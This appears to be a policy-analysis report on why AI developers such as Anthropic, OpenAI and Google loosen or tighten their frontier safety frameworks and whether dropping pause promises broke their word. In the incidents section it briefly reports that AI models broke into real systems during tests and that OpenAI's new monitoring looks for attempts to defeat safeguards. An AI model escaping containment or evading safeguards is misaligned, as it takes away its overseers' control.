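Every measure that compares old text with new contradicts the ratchet claim, which says that frameworks are never weakened. A single weakening disproves that claim, however the changes are weighted. The narrower claim that leading developers' pause promises now bind them less is also well supported by both the texts and the index, at least for Anthropic and Meta. This narrower claim doesn't depend on how anyone counts changes to the rest of the framework.

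Only Zhu's count supports the claim that developers loosen existing commitments more often than they tighten them, but the claim holds under every reasonable way of recalculating that count. Scores and grades can't contradict it, because new commitments can raise a framework's score even as its old ones become weaker. Meta is an exception, and Google's latest revision tightened existing commitments more often than it loosened them.

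Whether frameworks have eroded, in the ordinary sense that developers are now bound to less overall, depends much more on the measure. Anthropic and OpenAI are bound to less unless their additions are given a great deal of weight, although their grades from the Future of Life Institute went up. Google, xAI, Microsoft and Naver are bound to less only if additions count for less than other changes. Meta is bound to less only if a few changes, above all the removal of its ban on releasing high-risk models, outweigh dozens of others. OpenAI's result comes from a single revision, which the rewrite it announced in August could partly reverse.

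## Why developers amend their frameworks

Suppose Heron's developer amends its framework to test its models every six months instead of every three. It may have found that quarterly tests were too rushed to be reliable, or it may have wanted to save money. The amended sentence would be the same either way, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right by counting weakenings. They have to compare the developer's stated reason with the date of the change and the rest of the framework.

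Five causes seem likely, and they predict different patterns of change.

| Cause | Changes it predicts |
|---|---|
| Learning | Corrections in both directions, on subjects where the developer has gained experience |
| Cost | Looser commitments, shortly before a model would make them expensive |
| Competition and politics | Looser commitments where rivals have promised less and governments haven't acted |
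| Law | New commitments that match legal duties, and perhaps looser ones where the developer had promised more than the law requires |
| Incidents | Tighter commitments on whatever went wrong |

### The reasons developers give

| Revision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Fixed rules for testing and safeguards went out of date, and frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
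| OpenAI (April 2025) | Lessons from testing and from outside experts, more frequent improvements to models, and the chance that a rival would release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | The threats behind the security standard didn't call for protection against the excluded insiders |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Ambiguous thresholds, slow government action, and safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone |
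| Microsoft (February 2026) | "Regulatory obligations", for the new review interval |
| Anthropic, versions 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | Thresholds that better match the threats they are meant to catch |

### Learning from experience

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its first policy in several cases. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The policy also required tests to show that a model was at least a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous, and in one area Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to do this. Version 2.0 of the policy doubled the testing interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said the science of testing wasn't good enough to predict the right margin.

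These lessons are specific, and Anthropic volunteered the lapses behind them. But each time, it loosened the rule it had failed to meet, which is also what a company seeking convenience would do. A three-day delay doesn't explain why Anthropic added three months between tests. Its argument that less frequent tests would be better is more persuasive, and someone with access to the tests from before and after the change could check it.

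Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. It responded by tracking these gaps. However, version 2.0 of its framework replaced a fixed share of computing power for getting that performance with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers.

By version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic had mainly learned that thresholds were hard to apply. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests alone couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

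The dates support this account. Nine months before the rewrite, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed them. That uncertainty led Anthropic to add safeguards in 2025, but similar uncertainty became a reason to stop promising a pause in 2026.

An unclear threshold is a reason to redefine it or to act before a model reaches it, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the consequence of reaching it. Anthropic defends that step on political grounds, arguing that uncertain evidence makes a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

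Learning from experience should also lead developers to tighten some rules, because some will prove too loose. Google's April 2026 revision, in which tightenings outnumbered weakenings, fits this better than Anthropic's version 3.0, in which nearly all the changes to existing commitments were weakenings. Anthropic could reply that some of its early rules were deliberately cautious, so experience was always more likely to lead it to loosen them than to tighten them.

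Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework is a clearer example. Anthropic says readers of version 3.0 pointed out two unclear passages, and it reworded both within 37 days. This feedback explains the two clarifications better than it explains the version's other changes.

### Costs that come due

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that safety policies like Anthropic's "will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, they reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. If they are right, developers can be expected to loosen a commitment shortly before a model would trigger it. Three revisions came shortly before the release of a major model.

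| Revision | Date | Next major model | Days between | Did the model trigger a loosened commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second version | 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 1 | Not the competitor clause, but unknown for persuasion |
| Anthropic's version 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 | Yes, the security standard |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 42 | Unknown |

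A short gap between a framework revision and a model release is weak evidence on its own, because developers release models so often. If Heron's developer released a major model every 90 days and revised its framework on random dates, 47% of its revisions would fall within the 42 days before a release, and 9% within the last eight days. Developers also have an innocent reason to revise before a release, since they may want a new framework in force before they assess the next model.

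That could explain the one-day gap at OpenAI, which assessed o3 and o4-mini under its new framework and judged that neither reached High in any tracked category. The competitor clause applies only at High or above, so it did not affect their release. Persuasion is harder to judge because OpenAI had just stopped tracking it.

The cost explanation better fits Anthropic's May 2025 revision. Anthropic loosened a security standard eight days before applying it to Claude Opus 4. The company had known since releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next models might require that standard. Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic's security met the new version of the standard but not the old one.

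Anthropic might instead have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Or the text may have needed clarifying, because staff had disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop sophisticated employees at all. A security assessment from before 14 May could show whether Anthropic already met the old standard or fell short only in protecting against insiders.

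Cost doesn't explain everything Anthropic did that month. The company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them, and a company that cared only about cost would have decided that it didn't.

Anthropic had also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model, a deadline it would have reached with Opus 4. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of its policy, 52 days before releasing the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. But Anthropic's changelog lists the decision under version 2.1, in March 2025. The October change may explain why the promise had stopped making sense, but not why Anthropic waited five months to drop it, until shortly before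 it applied. Version 2.1 also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave the difficulty of meeting future requirements as a reason for amending its safety policy. It had put ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but thought the requirements at higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

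The arrival of Mythos gave outsiders another reason for suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks, and the company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. People inside Anthropic had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, so the idea wasn't a last-minute response to Mythos, but the company could still have timed the release of version 3.0 with Mythos in mind.

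An account from inside Anthropic suggests that cost affected more than the timing. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The policy would have required a commercially devastating slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

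If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic learned from experience that its rule was burdensome and that this burden could distort its tests. Anthropic would then have made the change both because of what it learned and because the change was convenient.

### Competition and politics

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competition from rivals as a reason for amending their frameworks, and OpenAI added its competitor clause for this reason. Anthropic writes that its approach since version 3.0 was "driven by a collective action problem". Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

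Anthropic also gives a political reason. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to require safeguards from every company. California, New York and the European Union did start to require frameworks. But Anthropic wrote that by 2026 policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level.

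If competition causes a revision, we would expect the developer to loosen the commitments that would put it at a disadvantage. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits this prediction, because Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do but kept the ASL-3 protections it could maintain even if competitors didn't match them.

Competition explains the timing less well, because Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it refused to use the risk from their models to excuse the risk from its own. Competition probably led to the 2026 change only in combination with something else, such as approaching thresholds that required expensive safeguards or fading hopes of federal regulation.

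Google's record also fits this explanation poorly. Two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Google tightened more commitments than it weakened. Rivalry can lead developers to promise more as well as less. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top", and it counts the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published soon after its own as a success.

Gallagher argues that the requirements in Anthropic's old policy were sound and that the policy failed because they applied to Anthropic alone, whereas Anthropic also blames the thresholds. A law that imposed the old requirements on every developer would test these explanations. Anthropic should be able to accept the requirements again if Gallagher is right, but if the thresholds were a large part of the problem, it would still want different thresholds.

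### Law

Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it lengthened its review interval from six months to twelve. Those obligations explain the choice of twelve months, but they did not require a longer interval, because the European code sets only a minimum frequency. Microsoft could have kept reviewing every six months and still complied.

Several other revisions came around the time legal duties began. Of the nineteen revisions in Zhu's collection, ten date from 2026, and xAI made another on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect. Five of the ten are Anthropic's, and the law is a poor explanation for those, because Anthropic uses a separate document for compliance. In June and July 2026 it amended that document to match changes it had already made to its voluntary policy. The other five came from five different companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Naver,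 which were each revising their frameworks for the first time.

A legal duty to publish a framework should lead developers to add whatever the law requires. Zhu traced six revisions made before 1 January 2026 and six made after. Developers added 52 commitments in the first six and 121 in the later six, although Meta added 57 of the 121. Weakenings fell from 78% to 72% of the changes to existing commitments, or from 76% to 60% excluding Anthropic. With so few revisions, differences between the companies could easily explain these figures.

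Legal duties may also lead developers to loosen their frameworks. xAI mostly tightened its existing commitments in December but mostly weakened them the following June, when it also replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with "systemic risk acceptance criteria". "Systemic risk" is a term from European law, so xAI may have dropped the limit as it adopted the regulators' vocabulary. xAI gave no explanation, so this is only a guess based on the wording.

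A developer that can be penalised for breaking its published framework also has a reason to promise less in it. Gallagher sees this in Anthropic's compliance document, which defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. But Anthropic may have written a separate document partly to keep its voluntary policy focused. Legal advice from late 2025 would show how much the fear of penalties mattered.

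### Incidents

OpenAI announced its August 2026 rewrite after the Hugging Face breach and the first warning about Astra. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company describes its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach. The breach and the warning about Astra came within weeks of each other, so their timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to the breach or to more capable models.

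OpenAI's new monitoring seems to be a response to the breach, because it covers some models below the Critical level and looks for attempts to defeat safeguards. The company is also using more computing power to understand how its systems reason, which suggests a wider effort.

Once OpenAI publishes the rewritten framework, its text will be better evidence of why the company changed it. New commitments on containing models during tests would suggest that the breach prompted the rewrite, while new safeguards for Critical models would suggest that Astra did. A looser promise to halt development at the Critical level would fit the cost explanation instead.

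Incidents don't always lead to amendments. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic may have changed its practice in response, but it hasn't amended its policy since.

### Evidence that would separate learning from convenience

Suppose the safety team at Heron's developer warns in a January memo that quarterly tests are missing jailbreaks because nobody has time to look for new ones. In April, the sales team complains that the next test will delay Heron's launch by three weeks. In May, the company switches to testing every six months and tells the public that it wants better tests.

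The public explanation is probably true if only the safety team's January memo exists, and probably an excuse if only the sales team's April complaint does. If both exist, it matters whether the company had already decided to act on the safety team's warning before the sales team complained.

Records of rejected alternatives would also help. When Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous, it could have promised to act earlier, as it had done in practice with Opus 4. Internal papers might show whether anyone proposed this for version 3.0 and why the company decided against it. For OpenAI, any persuasion tests of o3 run before the company stopped tracking persuasion would be useful. The higher o3 scored, the more likely it is that OpenAI made the change for convenience.

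Although staff testimony is easier to get, its reliability is harder to judge. Karnofsky's account is valuable because he acknowledges a commercial pressure that doesn't flatter Anthropic. But he led the rewrite and supports it, so accounts from colleagues who opposed it would be a useful check. Even sincere testimony can be biased, because people may find it easier to believe a rule is useless when it is about to work against their interests.

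## When loosening a commitment is legitimate

A developer's reasons for loosening a rule don't settle whether it was entitled to do so, which also depends on what it had led people to expect. It may break its word even if its reasons are good, and the change may reduce risk even if they are selfish.

The fullest argument about this followed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky (2026) defended the rewrite in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day the policy took effect. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on 1 April, argued against it and collected the views of other critics. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking its commitments later, and says essentially nobody wants it to pause senselessly just because it once promised to. But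 he argues that Anthropic still broke a promise and should lose trust as a result.

### The argument for revising

Karnofsky's case rests on four premises:

1. Anthropic always reserved the right to change its policy.
2. A pause by one company may not reduce risk if the others carry on.
3. Rigid commitments distorted Anthropic's safety work.
4. Commitments that a company won't keep mislead the public.

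He concludes that Anthropic was right to replace its promise to pause with commitments it can keep.

Anthropic said from the start that it would update the policy. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea behind such policies in 2023, adds that the idea included an escape clause. A developer could carry on if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted its other options, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

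Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, answered with the example of a website that tells a worried user it is committed to never passing on private messages. A week later, the website uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy, and passes them on. The website has followed its policy, but the user would rightly feel deceived. Even when a company has the right to revise its policy, a particular change may still break its word.

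A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless rival, and Karnofsky also doubts that its pause would alert governments. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic was in this zone after its biology tests proved inconclusive. He thinks a company that paused there would look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit.

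A LessWrong user called aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if nobody can measure the danger, no company knows which model will be destructive, so companies have more reason for caution. Another commenter compared the old promise to pause to nuclear deterrence. Retaliation does no good once the missiles have landed, but a credible promise to retaliate may prevent the attack. Similarly, a pause might be useless in the middle of a race, but a credible promise to pause could have slowed the race.

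One weakness of the comparison is that retaliation hurts a rival, while a pause helps it. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. A promise to pause could not have deterred rivals, but it could still have influenced them by example or by showing governments what to require.

This premise also supports only a weaker conclusion than Karnofsky's. He thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances and has described them in a private document, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a reliable rule. If he published the document, readers would at least know when one of the policy's main designers would recommend pausing.

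Karnofsky argues, from what he saw inside the company, that the higher levels of the old policy distorted its work. The policy worked well on jailbreaks, he says, because the target was ambitious but achievable. Blocking dangerous questions required many departments with different priorities to cooperate, and a public goal got them to do it. The higher levels had no such effect. Staff understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought impossible in the time available without a pause that might last years. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive. He compares this to a runner, who will finish a race faster by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for the world record.

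Critics don't accept weaker consequences as a remedy for understated risks. Aysja argues that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risks, its ability to govern itself is in doubt, and that removing the pause leaves it free to deploy unsafe models. Karnofsky replies that he was describing a psychological pressure, not orders from executives. The new policy removes only one source of that pressure, since Anthropic could still lose customers if it reported that a model was very dangerous.

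Mowshowitz doubts that goals without consequences will motivate people as strongly as the old policy did. Karnofsky believes most of that policy's force came from embarrassment and internal friction rather than the threat of a halt, but he calls this "very much an open question".

**Misleading commitments.** Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause, or slow down by much, because of a policy like this. He would rather the companies admitted it. He argues that a change at the last possible moment would teach other developers that they can scrap a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

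A developer can't excuse itself from a promise by predicting that it will break the promise, because the developer decides whether to keep it. Honesty is a good reason to disclose doubts early, but it is also a reason not to have made the promise. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy and should never have published it.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old text until Anthropic had to use its escape clause, and he concedes that waiting wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He rejected the idea partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow.

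### The argument that Anthropic broke its word

The critics' case has three premises:

1. Staff, policymakers and the public relied on the promise to pause.
2. A promise matters most when keeping it is costly.
3. Anthropic did not present its right to revise the policy as a right to drop its core.

They conclude that Anthropic broke a promise and that people should trust its newer commitments less.

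**Reliance.** Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic, in an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation.

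Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He wrote that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. But he questioned whether it had weakened regulation, since Anthropic had hoped its voluntary rules would become law.

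Karnofsky says he has seen few specific cases of people making important decisions because of the promise, and Hubinger says he was only explaining where the policy's lines were. Anthropic clearly gave the impression of a firm promise. The evidence that people acted on it and were worse off for it is weaker. Examples, with dates, of people who took a job or stopped supporting a law because of the promise would strengthen it.

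Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, could recall only one case in which someone at an AI company kept an earlier promise to do something expensive for safety. His assessment is too harsh, given that Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in 2025.

A better objection is that a promise to protect people loses much of its purpose if keeping it would put them in more danger, as Karnofsky believes pausing alone could. But the promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to act on its own judgement. If the company may drop the promise whenever it judges a pause to be useless, the promise no longer limits that freedom.

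Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only way to enforce the commitments. Both can be right, because people can think a change is wise and still hold the company responsible for breaking its promise.

Thomas points out that no version of Anthropic's policy explained exactly what a "commitment" was, or how to read one in a document the company expected to amend. But Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Whether those readers were right depends on what kind of statement Anthropic had made.

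### Promise, policy, forecast or aspiration

A developer can include the same plan in its framework as any of four kinds of statement, and what it owes readers if it changes its mind depends on which kind it used.

| Kind of statement | What Heron's developer might write | What it owes readers |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | You can rely on us not to release Heron until outside experts approve its safeguards. | To keep it, or to have a very strong reason not to and make amends |
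| Policy | Our rule is that outside experts approve safeguards before a release. | To follow the rule until it openly changes it |
| Forecast | We expect outside experts to approve Heron's safeguards before its release. | An honest estimate, and a correction if it changes |
| Aspiration | Our goal is to have outside experts approve every model's safeguards. | A real effort, and an honest account of any failure |

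Zhu's ladder of obligation separates forecasts and aspirations from firmer statements, but it can't separate promises from policies, because developers use "will" for both. To distinguish the two, readers have to look at what the developer says about future changes and how its leaders describe the text.

| Date | Anthropic's wording | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, version 1.0 | "We commit to pause"; most updates will be "incremental"; a substantial loosening is imaginable in an "extreme emergency" | A promise with a narrow exception |
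| October 2024, version 2.0 | A wider exception, for a rival that passes or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | A promise that depends on rivals |
| March and May 2025, versions 2.1 and 2.2 | "A public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | The same, though the summary leaves out the exception |
| February 2026, version 3.0 | A "voluntary framework", with recommendations that "we cannot commit to following" alone | A policy, with a roadmap of aspirations |

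In version 1.0, Anthropic described its ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It labelled its internal predictions about future models "not hard commitments", so it could have marked the pause as non-binding too, but didn't. It would loosen its rules only in an emergency, something like a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. It would also make its case publicly as far as possible.

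Some of the wording supports Karnofsky. Anthropic said the framework would "evolve over time" and only predicted that most updates would be incremental. At the British AI summit that November, Anthropic's chief executive called the policy "just a first attempt" that was almost certainly imperfect (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). But he also called it a formal directive of the company's board, and said that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train more powerful ones until safeguards were in place.

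Later statements reinforced the impression of a promise. When Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that "our commitments have held up pretty well". Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, took the policy to mean that if the company's tools outstripped its ability to control them, it "would stop building them". Anthropic itself wrote in version 3.0 that the previous policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. This summary left out the exception for rivals, just as some readers had overlooked it.

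The early policy is best read as promising an outcome while leaving the details open to change. Anthropic could change how often it tested models without breaking its word, but it couldn't drop its commitment to pause unless the policy's exception applied. Mowshowitz points out that this exception applied if a rival went first, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it once required.

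Critics and staff still disagree about what to call the new statements. Thomas says Anthropic is "committed" to its new reports under the current policy, while Habryka would say only that it "intends" to publish them. In the terms used here, publishing the reports is a policy. Anthropic should publish them as long as the rule stands, but readers have much less reason to assume the rule will last.

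### A middle position and its main worry

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, came to a more favourable view than Mowshowitz after a first reaction that was "rather negative". They consider three options that Anthropic had:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused when necessary, at the risk of falling behind its rivals.
- It could have kept the commitment and used its exception. That would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.
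- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last, partly because they had always thought a pause was unlikely. They agree with Anthropic that one company can't solve the problem alone, but think this reasoning means Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund's list is a little too short, because a company that drops one promise can choose how much to promise in its place. They suggest modest additions, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could have adopted both without risking a long pause.

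Their biggest worry about other companies is that those companies will copy the loosening and leave out the rest. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Suppose Heron's developer deletes its own promise to pause, cites Anthropic as a precedent, and publishes no risk reports. It would then have copied the change that saves money without the reports that inform the public. Karnofsky hopes companies will feel pressure to match the quality of one another's reports, but he acknowledges that nothing in the policy's text forces a report to be good.

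The revisions since then don't settle whether the worry is justified. In April 2026, Meta dropped its rule against releasing high-risk models but added dozens of commitments, and Google mostly tightened its existing ones. The worry would have stronger support if a company dropped a commitment, cited Anthropic's reasoning for doing so, and offered nothing in its place.

### Six tests

The arguments on both sides suggest questions to ask about any loosening:

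1. **Is there new evidence?** Karnofsky's strongest point is that experience exposed faults in the old rules. A developer that has learned nothing new is only changing its mind.
2. **Did the old text foresee the condition?** Nobody can complain of a broken promise if the developer uses an exception that it announced in advance.
3. **Did the change come before the threshold was near?** Early on, the developer doesn't yet know exactly what it will gain. Karnofsky's own objection to last-minute changes supports this test.
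4. **Did the developer explain the change specifically?** People who relied on a commitment need to know that it has gone.
5. **Is there a substitute of equal force?** It has to constrain the developer in the cases that the old commitment covered.
6. **Did someone other than the beneficiary judge the change?** As a commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out, Anthropic's leaders have a large financial interest in its success.

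How many tests a change should pass depends on the kind of statement being changed. For a forecast or an aspiration, a specific explanation is usually enough. A policy should change only for a reason, so new evidence matters too. A developer that loosens a promise should either meet a condition it announced beforehand or offer an equal substitute, and ideally pass the other tests too.

These six tests concern what a developer owes to people who trusted it. A change could fail all of them and still reduce risk, but outsiders would then have little reason to believe that it did.

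### Four cases

| Test | Anthropic's promise to pause | OpenAI's removal of persuasion | Google's deleted "2x" | A rewrite just after a model reaches the top threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Partly | None given | None given | Likely |
| Foreseen condition | No | Only in general | Only in general | Possibly |
| Threshold not yet near | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Specific explanation | Mostly | Partly | No | Depends on the developer |
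| Equal substitute | No | No | No | Depends on the new text |
| Independent judgement | Partly | None known | None known | Possible |

Anthropic loosened its promise to pause partly because it had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous, but some of its other reasons were old. Karnofsky calls the lack of regulation "not a very recent update". He had also thought from the start that no company could protect its models against states if powerful AI arrived soon. Yet in March 2025, Anthropic still described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By then, according to Thomas, staff had been able to read early discussions of something like version 3.0 of the policy for about two months. The public heard about it in February 2026.

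Anthropic acted before it reached the highest thresholds, but its leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross them within two years. It explained the change at length and didn't claim to be using its exception. The reports and roadmap it added don't stop a model in the cases where the pause would have. Its board approved the rewrite, and under version 1.0 the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before any change. That is some check, although the board also has a duty to the company.

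The change may have been wise, but it broke a promise, because Anthropic neither met its own condition nor offered an equal substitute. Karnofsky came close to acknowledging this when he said Anthropic had given the wrong impression. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, instead said, "I don't think we're making any kind of U-turn".

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework without ever saying which of its new criteria persuasion failed or giving evidence that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Outsiders can't tell how close its models were to the old threshold. OpenAI had labelled the 2023 framework a beta, so readers had reason to expect changes of some kind.

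Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had explained in a footnote to version 2.1 that it left persuasion out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". This partly supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is hard to fit into a framework. But Anthropic removed no existing commitment, whereas OpenAI withdrew a published threshold and replaced it with nothing that can hold back a model. Keeping persuasion as a Research Category would have been a fairer response to uncertainty, although it wouldn't have fully replaced the threshold.

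**Google's deletion of "2x"** is the smallest of the four changes and has the weakest public justification. Google may have had a good reason, such as finding that nobody could measure a doubling of AI progress. It could have explained that in one sentence, but instead it described the vaguer definition as "sharpened".

The figure only illustrated a policy, so Google didn't break a promise by removing it. Google still owed readers an explanation, and it could give one at any time without restoring the figure.

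A developer that rewrites its framework just after a model reaches the top threshold knows which model the existing rule will stop, so it has the most to gain from loosening that rule. It may also have better evidence than ever, because it can study the dangerous model directly. OpenAI is roughly in this position with Astra, although it announced its rewrite shortly before it classified the model as Critical. It had told readers to expect a revision by this stage, though not necessarily a looser one.

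The tests apply only to commitments that the new text loosens. If OpenAI adds its new monitoring and keeps its promise to halt development at the Critical level, it needs no special justification. If it instead lets development continue under constant monitoring, it would have to use results from Astra and from the incidents of July and September to show that the monitoring protects people as well as a halt would. Someone without a stake in the answer should check that evidence.

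Anthropic's first policy contained a good procedure for this situation. If a test showed that a model had reached a threshold and the next safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write better tests and update the policy "before continuing training". A developer that follows this procedure can correct a bad rule after a model has triggered it, but can't keep training the model while deciding whether the rule should apply.

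## Who can amend a framework, and what could make weakening harder

A procedure like that protects people only while the developer keeps it in the text. Under their current rules, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each delete a commitment without an outsider's consent or advance public notice. The table sets out the amendment rules in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's compliance document (the Frontier Governance Framework) and Google DeepMind's framework.

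| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group, any of five named officers, or executive leadership | Not stated |
| Who approves it | Board | Chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | Not stated; the legal department oversees the process | Not stated; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the update |
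| Who is consulted | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Two boards' bodies see material updates "for oversight" | Not stated |
| Notice before it takes effect | None required | Not stated | None required | Not stated |
| Duty to publish | New text by its effective date, with the differences in a changelog | Not stated | Changelog with reasons for material updates, within 30 days afterwards | Not stated, though the document lists past versions |

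Suppose Heron's developer decides on 1 March to test its models half as often, starting that day. Under Anthropic's rule, the public would see the new text that day. Under OpenAI's compliance document, the public might not see it until 31 March. The other two documents set no deadline for publishing it. None of the four makes loosening a commitment harder than tightening one.

Anthropic's trust has more power over individual decisions than over the policy itself. Any decision that relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument needs the trust's approval, but the board could delete that requirement after consulting the trust, even if the trust objected. Anthropic designed the trust to elect some of the company's directors, so it may have more influence over amendments than its consulting role gives it.

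At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is a weak check on amendments to the Preparedness Framework. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, but OpenAI now has two boards, one for the company and one for the nonprofit that controls it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring that created this arrangement, points out that OpenAI hasn't updated the framework to reflect the two-board structure.

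OpenAI's compliance document allows many people to propose changes, including the Head of Preparedness, but doesn't name who approves them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. Whether or not the report is correct, a company can empty a named role by reorganising, without amending the framework.

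Google does not name anyone who can amend its framework. A review of its April revision, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability. Microsoft has a 30-day deadline for publishing material revisions. Meta listed its changes in 2026, while xAI has never described its changes.

### Why a good promise becomes tempting to break

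Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but the planner would rather do something else when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government announces that it won't pay for flood defences on a flood plain, because it doesn't want people to build houses there. But once the houses exist, building the defences is the better choice. People expect this, so they build the houses.

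Heron's developer faces a similar problem. It is considering a promise to hold Heron back until its safeguards are ready. Suppose that, in millions of dollars:

- A promise that people believe brings in 30, from customers and recruits who care about safety.
- There is a 20% chance that Heron crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready.
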